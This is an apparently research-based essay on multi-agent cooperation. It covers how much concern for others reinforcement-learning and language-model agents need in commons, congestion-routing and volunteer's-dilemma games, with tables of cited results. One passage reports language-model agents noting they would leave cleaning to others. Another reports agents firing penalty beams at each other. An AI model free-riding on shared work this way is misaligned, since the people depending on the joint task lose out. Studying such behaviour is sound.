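The model assumes that the boats' captains know the payoffs and always choose the best response. Reinforcement learning agents are programs that start without this knowledge or ability and improve by trial and error, repeating whatever earned them reward. Willis and colleagues estimated how much concern for others such agents need, using games from Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents.

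In Commons Harvest, agents earn 1 point for each apple they collect from six patches. Apples regrow faster when more remain in the patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Willis and colleagues trained a single selfish agent first, then added others one at a time. They repeated this five times from different random starting points, or seeds. With two to four agents, the orchard stayed productive in all five runs. With five to seven, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and had nothing left to harvest.

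The researchers attribute the collapse to each agent bearing less of the harm from its own over-harvesting as the number of agents grows. This also happens with the boats, but the orchard doesn't grow when agents join, so there is also less fruit for each of them. Many simulations combine these two changes. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), for example, between 5 and 100 language-model agents share a pasture of constant size, so each agent's sustainable share shrinks as the population grows. Unlike the boats, agents in Commons Harvest can collect only so many apples in a given time, so a bigger orchard might well delay the collapse.

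The boundary between four and five agents may also depend on the learning algorithm. Willis and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that adjusts an agent's behaviour in small steps. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) reports that selfish PPO agents fail in a similar apple game across a range of settings. Agents trained with an older method, deep Q-learning, also ruined the commons at first, but developed avoidance strategies after much longer training. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) found that just two selfish agents over-harvested in a game with different rules and another algorithm. They collected 0.49 apples per time step, against 0.72 for agents that also cared about each other's future rewards and about equality, although this comparison used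 only one seed.

#### Measuring the required concern

To find the self-interest level s\*, Willis and colleagues started with the seven selfish agents that had ruined the orchard. They introduced reward exchange and gradually lowered the share of reward that each agent kept, training them for 9,000 episodes at each step. They then looked for the largest share at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total at any setting.

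They did the same in Clean Up, where apples grow only while a nearby river is reasonably clean. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the apples, so the game is a public goods problem as well as a shared resource problem. The table gives the average total for seven agents at the settings around the threshold, with the standard deviation across the five runs in brackets.

| λ | Share kept (s) | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
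|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.46 | 208 (231) | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 3,646 (416) |
| 0.40 | 0.29 | 540 (45) | 4,173 (374) |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 510 (48) | 4,613 (439) |
| 0.60 | 0.22 | 524 (30) | 4,289 (674) |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 (504) |

In Commons Harvest, the total nearly doubles between λ = 0.33 and λ = 0.40, and results vary less between runs. Willis and colleagues therefore put s\* between 0.29 and 0.33, which corresponds to a required λ of about 0.4. For Clean Up, they put it between 0.25 and 0.29, or a required λ of about 0.5.

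The difference between the two games' estimates is less certain than the estimates themselves. In Clean Up, the researchers ruled out λ = 0.40 because its p-value of 0.06 was below their threshold of 0.1. With the more usual threshold of 0.05, both estimates would be about 0.4. Seven boats on the lake would need a λ of 0.44 to reach 90% of the optimum. The learning agents' requirement is similar, but the games are too different from the lake for this to confirm the formula.

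These estimates also differ slightly from λ\* because they measure the concern needed to make a group cooperate after it has learned to be selfish. Keeping a group from becoming selfish may take less. When Willis and colleagues started from agents that had only ever played alone, a little less concern also led to cooperation, though more slowly. They did not compare the groups with a true optimum. Seven cooperating agents in Commons Harvest together still earned less than one agent did alone, because they got in each other's way, so the group would have earned more if one agent had harvested and the others had stayed out of its way.

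The most important gap is that Willis and colleagues measured s\* only for groups of seven. Their runs with one to six agents used only selfish agents, and show that small groups in Commons Harvest avoid collapse without any concern for others. They don't show whether the required λ would keep rising with twenty or a hundred agents or level off, as it does on the lake.

#### A dilemma that wasn't one

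A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, although it looked like one. Its five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give 1 point to the eater; green ones, which give 2 points split among everybody; blue ones, which give 3 points split among everybody except the eater; or orange ones, which destroy red ones. A green mushroom gives its eater only 0.4 points, so red looks like the selfish choice. But reward exchange didn't raise the total, and performance got slightly worse as agents kept less of their reward.

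In the environment Willis and colleagues studied, eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms later benefits when others eat green ones, so even a selfish agent does better with green. Five agents trained together from scratch didn't learn this, because the benefit arrives many steps later, and they ate almost nothing but red. When the researchers added agents one at a time, they learned to eat green. A group of learning agents can therefore do badly because its members haven't learned what is good for them, and more concern for others won't fix that.

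### Too much concern for learning

Full concern is always enough in theory, but learning agents often do worse with it than with moderate concern. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, trained seven agents in Clean Up at several levels of concern (λ). Groups with λ = 0.7 collected the most apples. Groups with λ = 1 collected the fewest and divided them least equally. Groups with λ = 0.2 collected fewer than those with λ = 0.7 because agents had too little reason to coordinate the cleaning.

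The agents weighed the logarithms of long-run rewards, so an extra apple counted for more when it went to an agent with few. When the agents instead had full concern for the plain total of rewards, the group collected about 40 apples per episode, compared with about 120 with logarithms. In that case, only two of the seven agents learned to harvest, and the others cleaned the river or did nothing.

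Xu and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for everyone's apples can't easily learn which of them its own actions produced. An idle agent in a productive group still receives a high reward. Willis and colleagues had a related problem in Clean Up, where one of their five runs became unstable once agents kept very little of their own reward. The problem should get worse in larger groups, since each agent's own contribution is a smaller part of the signal it learns from.

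The exact figure of 0.7 deserves little weight, because the best value was 0.5 with a second, noisier algorithm. Xu and colleagues also note that seven agents were too few to create real scarcity in their version of the orchard.

### Who gets the harvest

A prosociality weight makes agents care about the total payoff, regardless of who receives it. On the lake, any division of the best total effort is a social optimum, even if a single boat does all the fishing. Learning agents often end up with divisions almost as unequal.

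Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, compared selfish PPO agents with benevolent ones, which receive a bonus that rises with the other agents' average recent rewards. (Because the bonus uses a running total, its size doesn't convert neatly to λ.) The results for Clean Up are averages over eight runs:

| Number of agents | Total return, selfish agents | Total return, benevolent agents | Return of the poorest benevolent agent |
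|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 373 | 1,010 | 0 |
| 5 | 248 | 1,530 | 0 |
| 7 | 313 | 2,609 | 0 |

Benevolence raised the harvest at every group size but always left at least one agent with nothing. In the group of five, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. In Commons Harvest with seven agents, benevolence raised the total harvest from 211 to 657, but one agent took about 560 of that. Part of the increase may not come from concern for others, since just rescaling each agent's own reward raised the total to 302.

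With nine agents in Commons Harvest, nearly every kind of socially motivated agent failed. The benevolent groups' total scores averaged −2,268. Totals can fall that far below zero only when agents fire a beam at one another, which takes 50 points from the target. It is unclear why the agents fired, but this kind of failure cannot occur in the lake model, where boats can only fish.

Mohamed and colleagues tuned the strength of concern separately for each group size, so their results don't show whether one setting would work at every size. They did find a case where concern for each individual became too weak as the group grew. One of their methods averages an agent's concern over all the others, so in a group of n agents, its response to any one of them shrinks as 1/(n − 1). In a game where half the group must pull a lever to let the rest out of a room, agents trained this way reached at least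 two thirds of the optimum in groups of up to ten. In groups of twelve, they made no progress, even with the strength retuned.

#### Sharing the reward, or only caring about it

Reward exchange and built-in concern give an agent the same incentives but different incomes. In one of Willis and colleagues' runs of Clean Up, an agent learned to clean full time. It picked no apples but still received a share of every apple the others picked. At λ = 0.5 with seven agents, a full-time cleaner receives 12.5% of the whole harvest, and each of six equally busy harvesters gets 14.6%. If the agents merely cared about one another to the same degree, the cleaner would get nothing and each harvester would get 16.7%. This matters when agents work for different people, because the cleaner's user would then get no apples while its work benefited the other users. Contracts between fishing agents can address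 the same problem.

Another approach is to make agents care about how rewards are distributed. Mohamed and colleagues also trained five agents that lose reward for earning more or less than the others and that consider what the others can expect to earn soon. These agents collected 1,353 apples in Clean Up, about 12% fewer than the benevolent group, but the poorest got 252 and each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning. On the lake, logarithms like those of Xu and colleagues similarly make an equal split the only best outcome, while leaving the total effort at each λ unchanged when all the boats are alike.

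A preference for equality can't replace concern for the total reward, though. The selfish pair in Wei and colleagues' harvesting game stripped the orchard but scored 0.99 out of 1 for equality, because both agents ended up equally badly off. In groups of five, strengthening the preference for equality made no significant difference until it was extreme, and even then it didn't fully prevent over-harvesting. In groups of two, more concern for the other agent's reward did prevent it.

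Equal levels of concern may not be ideal either when a group has several jobs to do. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reviews earlier Clean Up experiments in which groups with mixed social preferences earned more in total than uniform groups. The agents that care most can do the cleaning while the rest harvest, which raises the group's total at the cleaners' expense. On the lake, a mixture is disastrous because the selfish agents take the fish that the others leave.

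Teams of current language models also come to divide the work this way. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) ran teams of them through several trials of a Clean Up variant and found that, for nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both cleaning and returns high. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cleaned less and earned less in later trials. After a successful trial, some agents wrote in their notes that they would rely on others to clean next time.

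## Congested roads: when concern helps, harms or misses the problem

A fisher on the lake decides how much to fish, but a driver takes up one car's worth of road and chooses only which road to take. An AI agent choosing which of several servers to run its one job on is in the driver's position. One selfish driver can therefore do less damage than one selfish fisher. But choosing between routes creates problems that concern for others can't solve, and some that it makes worse.

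### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described a version of the standard example in 1920. A wide road and a narrow road connect two towns. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road's travel time, in hours, equals the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and a full hour if they all do.

The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so selfish drivers all take it and the trip takes everyone an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, their trip would still take an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would fall to 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 60/45, or 4/3.

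Suppose there are so many drivers that each is a negligible part of the traffic, and a share x of them use the narrow road. One more driver there spends x hours on the road and adds a tiny delay for each of the others, which comes to another x hours in total. A driver with weight λ therefore compares (1 + λ)x with the one hour that the wide road takes. Drivers keep switching until the two are equal, which gives:

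**share on the narrow road = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)**

| λ | Share on the narrow road | Average trip (minutes) | Share of the possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 60 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 55 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 50 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 47 | 89% |
| 1 | 50% | 45 | 100% |

The savings are the same as for a very large fleet on the lake, because the algebra is the same.

A ratio of 4/3 is also the worst possible for any road network with many tiny selfish drivers, as long as travel times rise linearly with traffic. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) notes that the Braess paradox, in which a new shortcut slows everybody down, reaches the same limit. When roads jam more suddenly, selfish driving adds more delay, but a little concern also helps more. If the travel time on the narrow road is the tenth power of its share of traffic, the price of anarchy is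 3.5 for selfish drivers, 1.9 at λ = 0.1 and 1.07 at λ = 0.5. In *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (2008), Po-An Chen and David Kempe proved a general guarantee that the price of anarchy is at most 1/λ if every driver has a weight of at least λ.

Mixed populations do much better on the road than on the lake. If half the drivers have λ = 1 and the rest are selfish, the selfish half takes the narrow road, the caring half takes the wide one, and the average trip is as short as possible. The lake does worse because fifty selfish boats could do the fishing of a hundred, whereas each selfish driver takes up only one place on the road. The burden falls entirely on the caring drivers, who take an hour while the selfish ones take 30 minutes.

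### More drivers, with or without more road

Now suppose there are n separate drivers, where n is even. How the required weight changes as n grows depends on whether the road grows too.

If the narrow road gets wider in proportion to the total number of drivers, n, then k drivers on it take k/n hours each, and the best split still puts half of all n drivers there. A driver who then switches from the wide road to the narrow one cuts its trip from 1 hour to 1/2 + 1/n, a gain of 1/2 − 1/n. It delays each of the n/2 drivers already there by 1/n, for a total of 1/2. Dividing the gain by the harm gives **λ\* = 1 − 2/n**.

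If the narrow road stays the same as the number of drivers grows, it might take k/10 hours when k drivers use it, whatever the total. It is then always best for five drivers to take the narrow road and the rest to take the wide one. A sixth driver who switches to the narrow road saves 0.4 hours but adds 0.1 hours to each of the other five trips, or 0.5 hours in total, so λ\* is 0.8 whether there are ten drivers or ten thousand.

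| Number of drivers | λ\* if the road grows | Price of anarchy if the road grows | λ\* if the road stays the same | Price of anarchy if the road stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.998 | 1.33 | 0.80 | 1.003 |

Building more road calls for more concern, though this seems odd. On a small road, a driver who joins noticeably slows its own trip, which deters even selfish drivers a little. As the road gets larger, that effect vanishes, but the total delay to others doesn't. As with small increases in fishing, though, giving in to the last remaining temptations does almost no harm. With a thousand drivers, one who gives in adds a thousandth of an hour to the total travel time.

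This explains a puzzling claim by Apt and Schäfer, who describe their bounds on the selfishness level of congestion games as "independent of the number of players". For parallel roads with straight-line costs, their bound is:

**α ≤ (Δmax − Δmin) ÷ (2a(1 − δ)) − 1/2**

Here Δmax and Δmin are the highest and lowest travel times for a driver alone on a road, and a is the smallest amount by which one more driver slows any road that can get congested. The last term, δ, measures how far the best split is from perfect balance because each road must have a whole number of drivers. It is zero in the example above.

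The number of drivers doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through a. For the road that stays the same, a is always 1/10, so α is 4 and λ\* is 4/5. For the road that grows, a is 1/n, so α is (n − 2)/2 and λ\* is exactly 1 − 2/n. The bound is therefore independent of the number of drivers only if adding drivers doesn't change the roads. A computing service that adds servers as it gains customers is more like the road that grows.

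Even two drivers can need nearly full concern for each other. In one of Apt and Schäfer's examples, a slow road might take 2.9 minutes and a quick one 1 minute per driver on it. The best outcome is one driver on each road, for a total of 3.9 minutes. The driver on the slow road would save 0.9 minutes by switching but delay the other driver by 1 minute, so λ\* is 0.9.

### How concern can keep drivers on bad routes

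On parallel roads, concern usually helps. On more complicated networks, it can make a terrible outcome stable. Chen and colleagues give an example with three drivers and six stretches of road. With λ = 1, it works like this:

- Three of the stretches take 2 minutes per driver on them, and the other three take 1 minute per driver.
- Each driver has a short route, made up of one stretch of each type that no other driver's short route uses.
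- Each also has a long route, made up of the other two drivers' 2-minute stretches and one of their 1-minute stretches.

If everyone takes the short route, each trip takes 3 minutes. If everyone takes the long route, two drivers share every 2-minute stretch, and each trip takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 minutes.

Suppose all three drivers are on their long routes and one switches back. The other two are already using its 2-minute stretch, so that stretch now takes 6 minutes, and its 1-minute stretch takes 2. Its trip falls from 9 minutes to 8, but one of the others takes 10 minutes instead of 9. A selfish driver would switch anyway. The other two would then also gain by switching, and all three trips would soon take 3 minutes. A driver with λ = 1 has no reason to switch first, because the minute it saves adds a minute to another driver's trip. Three perfectly altruistic drivers can therefore stay on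 routes that take three times as long as necessary.

The table gives the limits Chen and colleagues report for separate drivers and straight-line costs, each as a ratio to the best possible total.

| λ | Worst equilibrium on any network | Upper limit on the best equilibrium on any network | Worst equilibrium on parallel roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
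| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formulas for the three columns are (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), 2/(1 + λ) and 4/(3 + λ). On a general network, concern raises the worst case and lowers the upper limit on the best case. Both happen because a driver who switches routes affects many others, and the more it cares about them, the fewer switches look worthwhile. This helps keep a good arrangement in place, but it can also preserve a bad one. The upper limit on the worst case is higher still when drivers have different levels of concern. It reaches 7 if some are fully altruistic and others selfish, though Chen and colleagues don't show that any network gets that bad.

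The problem is that drivers decide one at a time. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) describes the equilibria of altruistic drivers as local optima, where no single driver can improve total travel time by changing route. Two or three drivers changing together might improve it a great deal, so the paper studies groups that decide jointly. Drivers who all have λ = 1 and are each a negligible share of traffic can't get stuck like this on roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic. If any rearrangement of that traffic would lower the total, so would moving a small amount of it from one route to another.

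Agents that share costs can fall into the same trap. Suppose ten agents split the price of a data subscription that costs 20, when another that costs 1 would serve them all equally well. An agent that switches to the cheap one pays 1 instead of 2, but the other nine must then pay 2 more between them. At λ = 0.5, the agent gives their loss half weight, which cancels out its own saving, so nobody switches. Selfish agents would switch, and the most expensive subscription they could get stuck with would cost 10. In general, Chen and colleagues find that the price of anarchy in these games can be as high as n/(1 − λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches 1.

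In both worst-case examples, the agents are exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so slightly less concern would make them leave. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) develops a way to calculate how the price of anarchy depends on how strongly agents prefer their equilibrium choices. Even if these cases are rare in practice, a developer who sets λ to 1 has no guarantee of a better result than selfishness would produce.

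#### Choosing at random

The reassuring figures for parallel roads assume that each driver settles on a particular road. Suppose instead that ten drivers choose at random among ten identical roads, each of which takes 1 minute per driver on it. Each driver can expect to share its road with 0.9 others, so the drivers' travel times add up to 19 minutes on average, compared with 10 if each had its own road. Chen and colleagues prove that choosing at random is an equilibrium at every λ. When the others choose at random, every road looks equally good to a selfish driver and to an altruist. The altruist would take an empty road, but it doesn't know which one will be empty.

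### When only part of the traffic cares

Imagine 100 drivers, half altruists with λ = 1 and half selfish. All can use a bridge, where the crossing time is 0.6 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers using it. The selfish drivers can instead use a road that always takes 30 minutes, and the altruists can instead use a detour that always takes 54 minutes.

If everyone were selfish, the fifty drivers with the poor detour would use the bridge, the other fifty would take their own road, and each trip would take about 30 minutes. An altruist on the bridge delays the others by almost 30 minutes in total, while its detour takes 24 minutes longer than the bridge, so it leaves. But as the altruists leave, selfish drivers replace them until the bridge is as slow as before. The selfish drivers' trips still take 30 minutes, but the altruists' trips now take 54, which raises the average from 30 to 42.

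Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculated how much harm partial altruism can do when each driver is a tiny part of the traffic. He compared a mix of altruistic and selfish drivers with an entirely selfish population, for a broad class of networks. The worst-case harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it vanishes as the altruistic share approaches zero or one. It is also greater when delays rise more steeply with traffic. If delays rise linearly, total travel time for the mixed population can be up to 1.5 times that of the selfish one. This is a larger gap than the one between selfish drivers and the optimum, where the ratio is at most 4/3. In the bridge example, the ratio of mixed to selfish travel time approaches 1.5 as the detour approaches 60 minutes.

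The altruists wrongly assume that nobody will take the space they leave. An altruist that foresaw the selfish drivers' response would stay on the bridge. Concern therefore does harm here only when altruists predict poorly, although a Nash equilibrium requires each agent to reason this way, treating the others' choices as fixed.

Several conditions rule out this kind of harm. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and its impact on the price of anarchy*, find that on parallel roads open to everyone, the worst-case limits improve as average altruism rises. For separate drivers, they show this only when delay rises in a straight line with traffic. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, study large populations in which each agent chooses between two actions. They prove that altruists can make things worse only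 if total welfare is convex, which means that a mixture of the two actions does worse than the weighted average of everyone choosing one and everyone choosing the other. The opposite is true of Pigou's roads, where splitting the traffic is better than sending it all one way. Even when welfare is convex, altruists can do harm only if there are enough of them.

Their example of harm is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 21 if both cooperate and 20 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 22 and its partner gets 1. When everyone defects, the average payoff is 20. When about 47% of the population cooperates, it is only 16, because so many cooperators meet defectors. At that low point, adding or removing one cooperator wouldn't change the total, so if altruists make up at least 47% of the population, none of them has a reason to switch. But this equilibrium is very delicate. With slightly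 more cooperators, every altruist would want to cooperate, and with slightly fewer, every altruist would want to defect.

The examples with roads don't meet the definition of a social dilemma. In Pigou's case, neither road is the cooperative choice, because everyone taking the wide road is as slow as everyone taking the narrow one. The three drivers on long routes aren't in a dilemma either, since a selfish driver would leave. Someone who wants developers to build concern into agents, as Huang and colleagues do, could therefore reply that failures in congestion games don't count against using concern in social dilemmas. But the example from Hill and colleagues is a social dilemma. And a developer usually gives an agent one set of values for all the situations it will meet, so an agent made altruistic for dilemmas will be just as altruistic on congested roads.

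### Fifty agents and one warning

In all these examples, agents correctly predict the result of their own choices, or at least what would happen if nobody else moved. Experiments with language models show a different kind of failure.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 agents commute along one of two identical roads for 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini. A road took 20 minutes when empty and 100 minutes with everyone on it, so an even split gave everybody a 60-minute trip. Agents could see their own recent roads and travel times. They also received one of four daily reports, with these results:

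| Daily report to every agent | Average trip (minutes) | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | Nearly all switched roads every round |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | Swung back and forth less widely |
| Which road was less crowded | 64 | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip, with a warning that others may follow it | 95 | About 96% stayed on one road |

If each agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

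Agents that received the warning avoided the emptier road because they expected others to rush to it. The rush therefore never came, and the next day's report repeated the same tip and warning. All ten groups that received the warning became stuck in this cycle, and none escaped when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

Greater concern for others would not have helped. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent that switched would cut its own trip from 95 minutes to 26. It would also shorten the trips of the 46 agents it left behind by 1.6 minutes each, and lengthen those of the 3 agents it joined by the same amount. The others would save a net 69 minutes, exactly as much as the agent itself. Selfish and altruistic agents would therefore make the same move, and since an even split is already an equilibrium for selfish drivers, λ\* is zero. The problem was that the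 agents wrongly predicted what the others would do. An agent that expects a rush to the other road will want to stay where it is, for its own sake and everybody else's, so more concern would only give it a stronger reason to make the same mistake.

Different reactions to the warning did help, because the few agents who avoided the emptier road balanced the many who rushed to it. In groups of 20, the average trip took 71 minutes when every agent saw only yesterday's travel times. It took 65 minutes when 5 agents got the tip and warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did.

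The problem was worse for some models than for others. The warning added only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before choosing cut its average from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, averaged about 90 minutes with or without the warning. More reasoning doesn't reliably help, because copies of one model can all reason to the same wrong answer. The prompts may have encouraged this, since they told every agent to consider how others might react.

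#### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. People averaged about 62 minutes whether they saw travel times or the tip with the warning, which is what coin tosses would give. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, so their habits roughly cancelled out. Of 100 agents given the warning, 98 followed the tip less than 10% of the time.

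Another 240 people then shared the roads with agents in 24 mixed groups, all of which received the tip and the warning:

| Agents and people in the group | Average for people (minutes) | Average for agents (minutes) | Average for everyone (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61 | 61 | 61 |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 57 | 67 | 62 |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 44 | 80 | 71 |

The people learned to take the road the agents avoided. In the groups with 15 agents, they chose it 91% of the time, which brought the traffic almost as close to balance as the agents' choices allowed. They didn't need to understand what the agents were doing. When asked at the end, they estimated the share of agents at 63% to 69% on average, whether it was really 25% or 75%.

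The result resembles the bridge example, in which altruists took the slow route and selfish drivers benefited, except that here nobody intended a sacrifice. If agents drove or booked for real clients, the clients would bear the delay, and the average for the whole group would not show it. With 10 agents and 10 people, that average was only two minutes above the ideal, but the agents took nearly ten minutes longer than the people.

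### When capacity is scarce

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether more varied or more adaptable agents share a resource better. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on small, old language models, such as GPT-2, to represent AI built into cheap devices. Each model predicted the next round's demand from recent demand, and the experiment turned that prediction into a probability that the agent would try to use the resource. Some agents tended to follow their model's prediction, while others tended to do the opposite.

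Johnson compared five types of group, from simple to sophisticated:

- agents that tossed a weighted coin, with a chance of going equal to capacity divided by the number of agents;
- identical models that learned from their results;
- different models that didn't learn;
- different models that did;
- different models that learned and also formed factions with similar agents.

When the resource could serve fewer than about half the agents, the coin-tossers overloaded it least and the identical learners overloaded it most. When it could serve more than about 60% of them, the two most sophisticated groups hardly ever overloaded it. The crossover stayed near one half in groups of 7, 11 and 15, so it depends on capacity per agent rather than the number of agents alone.

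The results depend on how many agents move together. Identical learners can all go at once, while groups with factions usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one agent on its own. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two, but not one with room for four. Using different models therefore doesn't guarantee that the agents' choices will differ enough. Groups with different models did better than identical learners when capacity was scarce, but worse than agents that flipped coins.

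The comparison isn't entirely fair to the sophisticated groups, because the coin-tossers had the right average demand built in, while the other agents never learned the capacity. However, the near-zero overload at high capacity is partly due to unused capacity. In the groups with factions, only three or four agents tended to go even when there was room for six. Other researchers have found more severe underuse in groups of AI agents.

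Larger models have similar trouble. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put three or four agents in much the same game and told them the capacity. Groups of larger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller ones, such as Claude 3 Haiku. Tossing coins would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds. Other settings also varied between the runs, so the difference between larger and smaller models is less certain than the difference between either group and coin-tossing. Mori and Johnson argue that the overloading happens because agents with similar reasoning and the same history tend to make the same decision at the same time.

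In these two experiments, more concern for the other agents' scores could have made overload worse. An agent scored a point for going when there was room or staying away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. Suppose two of seven agents go to a resource with room for two. They score a point each, and the five that stayed away lose one each. A third agent would lose a point whether it went or stayed away, but if it goes, the first two lose a point each and the four that stayed away gain one each. The total rises from −3 to +1, so an agent with any positive λ would rather cause the overload.

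The same rule affects Johnson's finding that some agents do very well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, agents in one faction won 84% of the time, even though the resource was overloaded in about 92% of rounds. Nearly all of those wins must have come from staying away, so the winners rarely got to use the resource.

Concern for whether other users get served would be more useful, because it would give agents a reason to hold back when too many want to go. But seven equally considerate agents would still need a way to decide which two should go. If each of them tossed a suitably weighted coin, they would overload the resource in about 32% of rounds and sometimes leave it empty. A rota would prevent both problems, even if all seven were selfish.

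## Volunteers and thresholds: when one agent's action rarely matters

Sometimes a group needs only one member, or a certain number of members, to do some work that benefits everyone. Suppose a shared booking service develops a fault, and the operator will fix it as soon as anyone reports it. If an agent writes the report, its user loses one minute. The repair saves every user two minutes, including the reporting agent's user, and a second report adds nothing.

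*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) introduced this kind of game. The best outcome is for exactly one agent to send a report, and the difficulty is choosing which one. If the agents know who it is, they need no concern for each other and λ\* is zero, because the chosen agent would save one minute by staying silent but lose two. If the report took longer than two minutes, no selfish agent would write it, and λ\* would fall with group size as it did for the shared notes.

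### One report is enough

Identical agents that can't agree on who should report can only choose at random. Let c be the cost of helping and b the benefit to each member of the group. A selfish agent is willing to leave its choice to chance only if helping and not helping are worth the same to it, which means that the chance of nobody else helping, multiplied by b, must equal c. If each agent stays silent with probability q, then qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, which gives:

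**chance that nobody helps = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))**

The probability that no agent reports the fault rises towards c/b as the group grows, because the drop in each agent's likelihood of reporting outweighs the increase in the number of agents who could.

Now give each agent a prosociality weight. If nobody else would have reported the fault, a report also saves the n − 1 other users b each, so the agent values it at b(1 + λ(n − 1)). Putting that in place of b in the formula gives these results for c/b = 0.5:

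| Number of agents | Nobody reports, λ = 0 | Nobody reports, λ = 0.01 | Nobody reports, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 42% | 23% |
| 100 | 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

A small fixed weight is enough to reverse the effect of group size. With a hundred agents and λ = 0.1, a report that makes the difference is worth 10.9 times as much to an agent as it would be to a selfish agent. The agents duplicate some work, sending about three reports on average, but the two wasted minutes are few compared with the 200 that a repair saves.

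Archetti (2009), in *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group*, derived the same formula for animals that warn each other of predators, with genetic relatedness in place of λ. He found that failure becomes less likely only once the group passes a certain size. At λ = 0.01, for example, failure becomes more likely as the group grows to about ten agents, and less likely beyond that.

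The improvement also depends on each user getting the full benefit. Suppose the repair saves 20 minutes in total, however many users share it. With λ = 0.1, the chance that nobody reports the fault rises from 23% for ten agents to 46% for a hundred. Archetti found that when group members share the loss from failure, somebody is usually most likely to help in a medium-sized group.

The selfish model predicts that in a larger group, each person volunteers less often and the group fails more often. According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm the first prediction but typically don't find that larger groups fail more often. A little concern for others could explain this, but so could caution about unknown odds. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) shows that if people dislike unknown odds, large groups can contain some members who always volunteer and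 others who never do, so somebody always helps.

Developers might try to copy this by making a few agents report every fault they find. In *Free Riding on Altruism and Group Size*, Hindriks and Pancs (2002) found that such unconditional altruists usually make no difference, because selfish players contribute correspondingly less. Altruists make a difference only when they are so common that the selfish players stop contributing altogether.

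In a large group, though, even a small share of committed reporters can make a report more likely. Selfish agents in a group of ten each report the fault with a probability of 7.4%, so if each agent has a 5% chance of being a committed reporter, the selfish ones report less often and the overall rate stays the same. In a group of a hundred, the selfish rate is only 0.7%. A 5% chance of being a committed reporter is far above that rate, and the chance that nobody reports would fall from 50% to 0.6%.

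### When a majority must act

Suppose instead that 101 agents are running jobs on a server that will crash unless at least 51 of them postpone their jobs. Postponing delays an agent's user by one minute, and a crash delays every user by two minutes.

An agent's choice affects the outcome only if exactly 50 of the other 100 agents postpone. Game theorists call an agent in this position pivotal. If each of the others postpones with a probability of one half, the chance of being pivotal is about 8%. Postponing then saves the agent's own user 0.16 minutes on average, which isn't worth a minute, but it also saves each of the hundred other users 0.16 minutes. An agent with a λ of at least 0.053 will therefore postpone. If P is the chance of being pivotal, the general rule is:

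**λ needed = (c/(bP) − 1) ÷ (n − 1)**

This differs from λ\*, which applies when agents already expect the best outcome. If exactly 51 agents will postpone and they all know it, each is certain to be pivotal, and even a selfish one won't back out.

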